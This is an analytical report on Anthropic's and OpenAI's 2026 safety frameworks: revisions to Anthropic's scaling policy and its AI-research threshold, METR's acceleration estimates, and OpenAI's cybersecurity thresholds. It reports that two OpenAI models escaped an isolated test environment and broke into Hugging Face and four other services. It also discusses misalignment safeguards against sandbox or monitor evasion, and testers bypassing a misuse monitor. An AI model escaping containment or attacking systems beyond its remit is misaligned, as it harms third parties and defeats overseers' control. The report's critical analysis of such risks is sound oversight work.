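Habryka nonetheless thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable". He also thought the company should never have published it and should be held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz reports that essentially none of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Some wanted it to stop for other reasons. The critics agreed that a company that breaks a commitment should be trusted less, even if breaking it was the right decision.

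### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

One argument for the change is that a hard trigger can discourage developers from judging honestly whether it has been met. The argument starts from the lack of clear evidence. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. It then supported a lengthy laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models.

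Somebody at the company must then judge an ambiguous case. If declaring the threshold crossed would halt the company's work, that person has a strong reason not to declare it. The trigger may fail to stop the danger and also mislead the public about it. Karnofsky expected risk reports to be more candid if their conclusions carried no drastic consequences. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its lower AI research threshold, while admitting that such assessments were more subjective than it would like.

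Critics reply that an honest determination is worth less if it has no consequences. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions now that it can continue without them. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic finds the danger unacceptable in a risk report but defends a release anyway, it will not face the outcry that breaking a pause commitment would have caused.

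The argument also supports another remedy, keeping the trigger but having someone with nothing to lose decide whether it has been met. Anthropic's answer is that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of outside review. That is a reasonable ground for introducing the review gradually, but a weak one for removing the trigger in the meantime. Anthropic also still has an incentive not to declare a model highly capable, because doing so can expose it to compulsory review or, in some circumstances, a delay.

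### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

Anthropic could always revise the policy with its board's approval, and from 2024 it had the competitor clause. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in his paper for the Carnegie Endowment the same year. A careful reader of these texts would not have taken the commitment to pause as binding in all circumstances.

Many people took it that way, and Anthropic gave them reason to. In its statement on the British proposal, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses.

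Anthropic writes in Version 3.0 that its earlier commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This supports the critics' reading, but it leaves out the competitor clause in Anthropic's own footnote.

Hubinger maintains that he was explaining where the lines were and never said that they could not move. His words allow this reading, but someone deciding whether to trust the company would probably have taken them as a firmer commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remark out of context but accepts their broader complaint. He wrote that the wording of version 1.0 and the statements of many employees gave a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than made sense. Thomas includes himself among those who acted poorly.

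Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on favourable conditions. He argued that the company had used these commitments to dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed that it had weakened regulation.

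On the timing, Thomas answered that there had been no single moment of decision. Staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and to fairly similar drafts for at least three months before its release. When Anthropic reissued its pause commitment in March and May 2025, its employees could therefore already read about a possible replacement. Companies consider many changes that they never make, but employees, unlike outsiders, had a reason to discount the commitment.

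The escape clauses do not settle the dispute, because Anthropic did not use them. By its own account, the situation they were meant for had not arisen. Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy, just as the harbour council could repeal its trigger by a simple vote. An escape clause can limit the excuses for departing from a promise only if changing the promise is no easier than using the clause.

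### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open, and that Anthropic largely grades its own work. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company would not keep. They value the risk reports, particularly because these can cover models used only inside the company. In their view, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what its competitors do.

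Version 3.0 was partly a response to new evidence. Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to measure than it expected, which was a good reason to change how it assessed them. There was less new evidence for removing the pause. Anthropic says it recognised from the beginning that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later standards alone. It had hoped governments would be helping by then, but they were not.

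Anthropic can fairly argue that a lone pause does less good if governments do not follow, so their inaction was relevant evidence. But its commitment had a clause for recklessness by others, and Anthropic removed the pause before anyone had met that clause's conditions. On balance, this part of the change eroded the commitment by openly redefining the prescribed response. Anthropic deserves credit for making the change before it reached the higher thresholds, instead of waiting and explaining them away.

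### Commercial and political pressure

Anthropic named politics as a cause, citing in its announcement an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which the US government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the change to competitive pressure, an account that Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

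A long pause could also have considerably reduced the wealth of the senior employees who had vouched for the old policy. Habryka pointed out that they were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and in many cases billions. This gave them a motive to avoid a pause, but it is not evidence that the motive decided the matter, and Anthropic's published reasons do not mention revenue or investors.

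In early 2026 Anthropic was also in a confrontation with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Neither the new policy nor its announcement mentions the dispute. Thomas's account also dates the first discussions of the rewrite to January 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that the two events are connected.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in that confrontation, which leaves him more hopeful about stands that companies take now than about those they say they will take later. This fits Kydland and Prescott's analysis, in which the maker of a promise gets much of the benefit before having to keep the promise, whereas a company that refuses a customer loses the business immediately.

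### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its remaining commitments did not cover. This gave readers some reassurance but placed no new obligation on Anthropic, which had always been free to pause. The same version clarified the definition of the AI research threshold.

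Under version 3.2, effective 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of a risk report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's summary. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work, because someone other than its executives can now request a review, even for a model below the threshold at which review is compulsory. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

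On 26 May version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic said would "better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.1 the threshold applied to a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the revised threshold, as it stands in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes it harder to reach. The overall effect is unclear without knowing how particular models perform.

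Version 3.4 keeps the statement that Anthropic cannot commit unilaterally to its industry recommendations. It also makes the AI research threshold harder to reach than in version 3.1.

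## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, which it had made harder to reach four months earlier. The threshold is intended to identify the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner. Its indicator compares the actual pace of AI progress with the pace without AI's help. Anthropic had to estimate the result, because nobody can observe the pace without AI's help and much of the evidence about the actual pace is confidential.

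### How the definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. In February 2026 it replaced both levels with a single threshold, which it then redefined twice.

| In force from | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
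| 24 February 2026 | A model could deliver in one year as much AI progress as took two years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 2 April 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration |
| 8 July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped much, and greater acceleration must seem likely |

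Under the 2025 rules, if a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to report the main risks of that model pursuing harmful goals and how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level. It published a report anyway because, according to its log of updates, it had already promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain decision, because Anthropic would publish the report whether or not the model had reached the level.

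The February wording, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), could refer either to the pace at which AI's abilities improve or to the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is far more demanding. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times, into one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

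Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at around 12 times. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic would have met a threshold based on doubled productivity some time ago.

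The April version also dropped the fixed baseline period of 2018 to 2024. Outsiders could have estimated the pace of progress in those years from published results, but Anthropic now compared progress with a hypothetical pace. The company said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the changelog.

Suppose a capability index would gain 5 points a year without AI's help and gains 10 with it, and its best sustained gain before AI helped was also 10 points a year. Under the April wording, the pace has doubled. The July revision also requires Anthropic to compare the pace with the earlier best, and by that measure it hasn't doubled. The index would have to gain 20 points a year to pass both tests.

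Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that AI in such a case may only be offsetting a slowdown, so progress could continue at a steady rate rather than keep accelerating. The reason is coherent, and Anthropic announced the change. But the reason would have been equally good in April, and the revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models. The extra test matters only if progress without AI would have fallen below its earlier best, so it is unclear whether the test changed any determination.

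### What the policy requires at the threshold

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund write that the company is instead committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, and an "eyes on everything" system in which Anthropic would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or models.

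Anthropic must also test Claude's behaviour systematically and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same. It must publish its progress in risk reports, which at least one disinterested outside party must review. Some of this work began long before the determination. For instance, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

The stricter consequences apply to "highly capable" models: compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, and delays that depend on what competitors have. Anthropic defines these models as ones it concludes have crossed the research threshold. The definition is awkward because the second route to the threshold measures a trend across models, not the ability of any one model.

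### The August risk report

Anthropic's evidence on this risk had already drawn criticism. In May METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

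Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less sure of that rating because its best tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic considered the threshold unmet but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

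The public and private versions differed in tone. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

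In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. However, Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

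The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Even a better estimate would still have depended on a guess about progress without AI.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day METR also published a broader investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

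The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
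| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow and that the tests were becoming too easy. It said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

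The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much less clear from public models alone, and that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This share is important because the policy compares the current pace with the pace expected without AI. Suppose that the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, and that AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9:

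pace without AI = 1 + (20% × 0.9) = 1.18

current pace ÷ pace without AI = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

By these figures, Anthropic's pace was less than double what it would have been without AI. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 2.1, just past the threshold. The result would also be higher if progress without AI would have slowed, as it might have if new ideas were getting harder to find.

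Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, read the evidence differently and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Careful people could therefore accept METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

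### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

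This concern is legitimate, because a company that published its most effective research methods could speed up the race it worries about. Anthropic also let METR state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing, though this review was lighter and involved much less access to sensitive data.

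The redactions nonetheless mean that the public must trust METR, whose position is somewhat awkward. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

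Employees are another possible check because Anthropic expects those who see an unredacted risk report to object if the public version hides too much. In July it narrowed that group from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some evidence. Other staff still receive a version with few redactions, but they may not see the evidence that a close determination depends on.

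### The statements of November

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it amended the prospectus to admit that it had already failed to notice one in time.

| Date | Statement | What it concerned |
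|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report: threshold not met | Models as of 15 July |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus: Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | The near future |
| 5 November | METR: plausible that it had already been met | Models as of 15 July |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2: not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One new model |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus: threshold met | Expected models and the overall rate of progress |

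All of these can be true. Something can be both plausible and unlikely, and most of METR's own researchers seem to have held both views about July. The statement of 9 November was about what one model could do, while in the statement of 10 November Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", so the two are compatible even though they look most at odds. Similarly, the harbour council could report a reading of 34 cm and decide the same day to start building because it expected 35 cm next year.

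METR's conclusion about catastrophe is compatible with either determination. The threshold marks a pace of research that could quickly increase several dangers, and Anthropic can reach that pace before any of its models can cause a catastrophe.

It makes sense to base this trigger on expectations, because test scores reveal acceleration only after researchers have built the improved models. A company that waits for the scores will act late. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports Anthropic's forecast. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted the forecasts METR had seen.

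### Anthropic's conduct after the determination

The first visible change was in the prospectus, from which Anthropic removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company said that it was "evaluating the implications" of its determination, was still assessing the data and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report.

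It is unclear what else Anthropic had to change after meeting the threshold. It had adopted the roadmap goals in advance and was already working towards some of them. The compulsory outside review and the conditional delays apply only if Anthropic has, or in one case is about to have, a highly capable model, and it had just judged that its newest model did not qualify. So it had met the threshold without clearly triggering the strictest consequences. Anthropic may not have intended this result, but it follows from a policy in which the threshold depends on a trend and most of the response depends on a model's capabilities.

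### A late determination or an early one

The evidence that Anthropic made the determination late comes mainly from August. Since April, the policy has covered expected as well as observed acceleration. By August, Anthropic's central estimate of acceleration was just below two, and it thought that it might already have passed two. It also believed that AI was a key factor in the continuing trend. It could reasonably have expected to cross the threshold soon, which was enough under the policy's wording. Instead, it told the public that acceleration was below two. It made the determination three months later, five days after METR published its doubts.

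Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold. METR's staff had finished their work at Anthropic by then, but METR had not yet published anything. The policy also does not specify how far in the future an expected doubling can be. If any future doubling counted, Anthropic could have declared the threshold met years ago, and the rule would have been useless as a trigger.

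Anthropic can be seen as cautious because it acted before the evidence from current models required it to. Its newest model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and METR's main estimate was still slightly below two in October. A company determined to avoid the threshold could plausibly have kept saying for some time that it had not yet reached it.

The determination probably came a few months late given what Anthropic expected, but early given what its models had shown. The August wording was a mild form of delay, since Anthropic told the public less than it told METR about how close the call was. The November decision was more candid. It fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would judge its models more honestly if a finding had no drastic consequences, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have made the same finding if it had required a pause.

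The finding also did not clearly go against Anthropic's commercial interest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that AI-accelerated research is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it. An investor who accepted that plan could have seen the news that research was about to double its pace as a reason to buy.

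## OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability, until it had worked out suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached that level. It released Astra to the public 27 days later. Before its own models reached the higher thresholds, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, but OpenAI's promise was still in force when it announced that Astra might have reached the level it covered.

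### The framework of April 2025

OpenAI made the promise in the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, according to the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

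| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do in cybersecurity | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets |
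| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the standards, which makes it shorter than it sounds. But OpenAI also says elsewhere in the framework that a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the company has to meet its standards as well as write them. It does not define "development". A strict reading would include all further training of the model, and perhaps of its successors, while a lenient one would exclude the testing and safety training that OpenAI needs to design the safeguards.

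OpenAI described its High safeguards at length in an appendix but wrote no equivalent for Critical. It had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt was therefore a placeholder for standards that OpenAI intended to write before they were needed.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. The person who decides whether to halt development is therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk,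 an instruction in tension with a duty to halt.

An escape clause also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's escape clause, which also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its public statements about Astra.

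### GPT-5.3-Codex and the condition of autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High ability, so it assumed that it did. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and passed the company's warning level on all three of its main tests. OpenAI regarded passing these tests as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The model also failed every challenge in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, a security company.

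This determination was cautious, much like Anthropic's when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. OpenAI added protections against misuse, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and checking the identity of some of them. It judged these sufficient even though testers had found six ways to fully bypass one of the main monitoring components. The framework sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently" reducing a risk, so outsiders cannot easily dispute such judgments.

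The public argument was about a different requirement, safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that a High rating called for. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said a model needed them only if it combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Whether OpenAI was right also mattered legally, because California's SB 53 had begun to require large developers to follow their published frameworks.

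The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the requirement applied, not about the state of the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

The framework's requirements support the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability, with no condition about autonomy. It listed no such requirement for biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, also treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards.

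OpenAI bases its reading on the description of the risk next to that list. There it wrote that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control over every other risk. If the safeguards exist to prevent that, a model without such autonomy might not need them. This is a reasonable inference about the rule's purpose, and OpenAI had written the phrase ten months earlier, before it had any such model to release.

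Another table in the framework, which covers risks that OpenAI was still studying, does little to settle the matter. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any category. This could apply to every High model or only to High models that are also autonomous, and OpenAI labelled the entry a "potential response".

In the appendix on safeguards, OpenAI lists several arguments it could use to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from misalignment. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, with tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement. OpenAI would have had little need to list it if models without autonomy were exempt from the start.

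On this reading, OpenAI could have complied without building new safeguards, by testing the model's autonomy and reporting that it was too limited to be dangerous. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that these substitutes and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy.

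Some of the evidence in the company's own safety report suggests otherwise. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a catastrophic attack unaided, which is how the framework defines long-range autonomy. The model's failure on Irregular's scenarios is evidence that it could not.

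OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy, even though it could not reliably measure autonomy either. The assumption about hacking triggered safeguards that OpenAI had already built, whereas assuming autonomy would have triggered safeguards that it had not finished.

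The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, although OpenAI's is not absurd. The episode is a case of explaining away, since OpenAI accepted the High rating and then argued that part of the response did not apply. In the safety report, OpenAI openly called its own wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions, but it did so on the day it released the model. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

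### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

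Several specialists interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) thought that this met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" supported this view because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" Critical and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not qualify as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

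OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and a board committee.

Johnston also described how OpenAI might contest the rating. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI could argue that a Critical model must also be able to find the most serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. It could also argue that a handful of companies do not count as "many" critical systems.

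But these objections about severity apply to only half of the definition. Under the other half, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The models in July had a test to pass and chose their own targets, so the broad-goal condition looks easy to meet. To reject the rating, OpenAI would also have had to argue that the attack was not new enough or that the targets were not well defended.

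The reduced safeguards do not weaken the evidence either, because testing this way is close to what the framework prescribes. Under the framework, OpenAI should measure ability on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, since an attacker might get around the refusals.

OpenAI later said that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra, which had played no part in the incident, was the first model it had designated as Critical. OpenAI therefore had not given the other model from July that designation, and its announcements about Astra do not explain why. It may have had good reasons, but without a published determination, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had concluded that the model fell below the Critical threshold or had delayed deciding.

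The incident also reopened the argument from February. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to be the autonomy OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

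OpenAI had effective protections for its customers' use of its models but had not applied them to its own tests. The Midas Project had complained about a similar gap. The omission does not prove that OpenAI broke the rule, because a security test may not count as large-scale internal deployment.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

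### Astra from August to September

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, in which the model acts on its own, including during training. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

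OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Much other work involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, but smaller-scale training and testing continued.

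On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system, the sort of severity Johnston had thought in July might be missing.

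In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back until 28 August |
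| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Paused from 7 August, to resume once it met them |
| Smaller-scale training and testing | Continued under stricter controls |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Public release of Astra | Delayed until 3 September, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to selected testers |

OpenAI has linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and has not given its dates, so some or all of it may have come before 7 August. The pause is better evidence of how the company reacts to an accident than of how it responds to a trigger. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are more clearly a response to the threshold. The incident and the threshold both seem to have caused the delay to the large run.

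### Halting and pacing

OpenAI took steps that a company set on ignoring its framework would have avoided. It acted as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability, and it told the public within a day.

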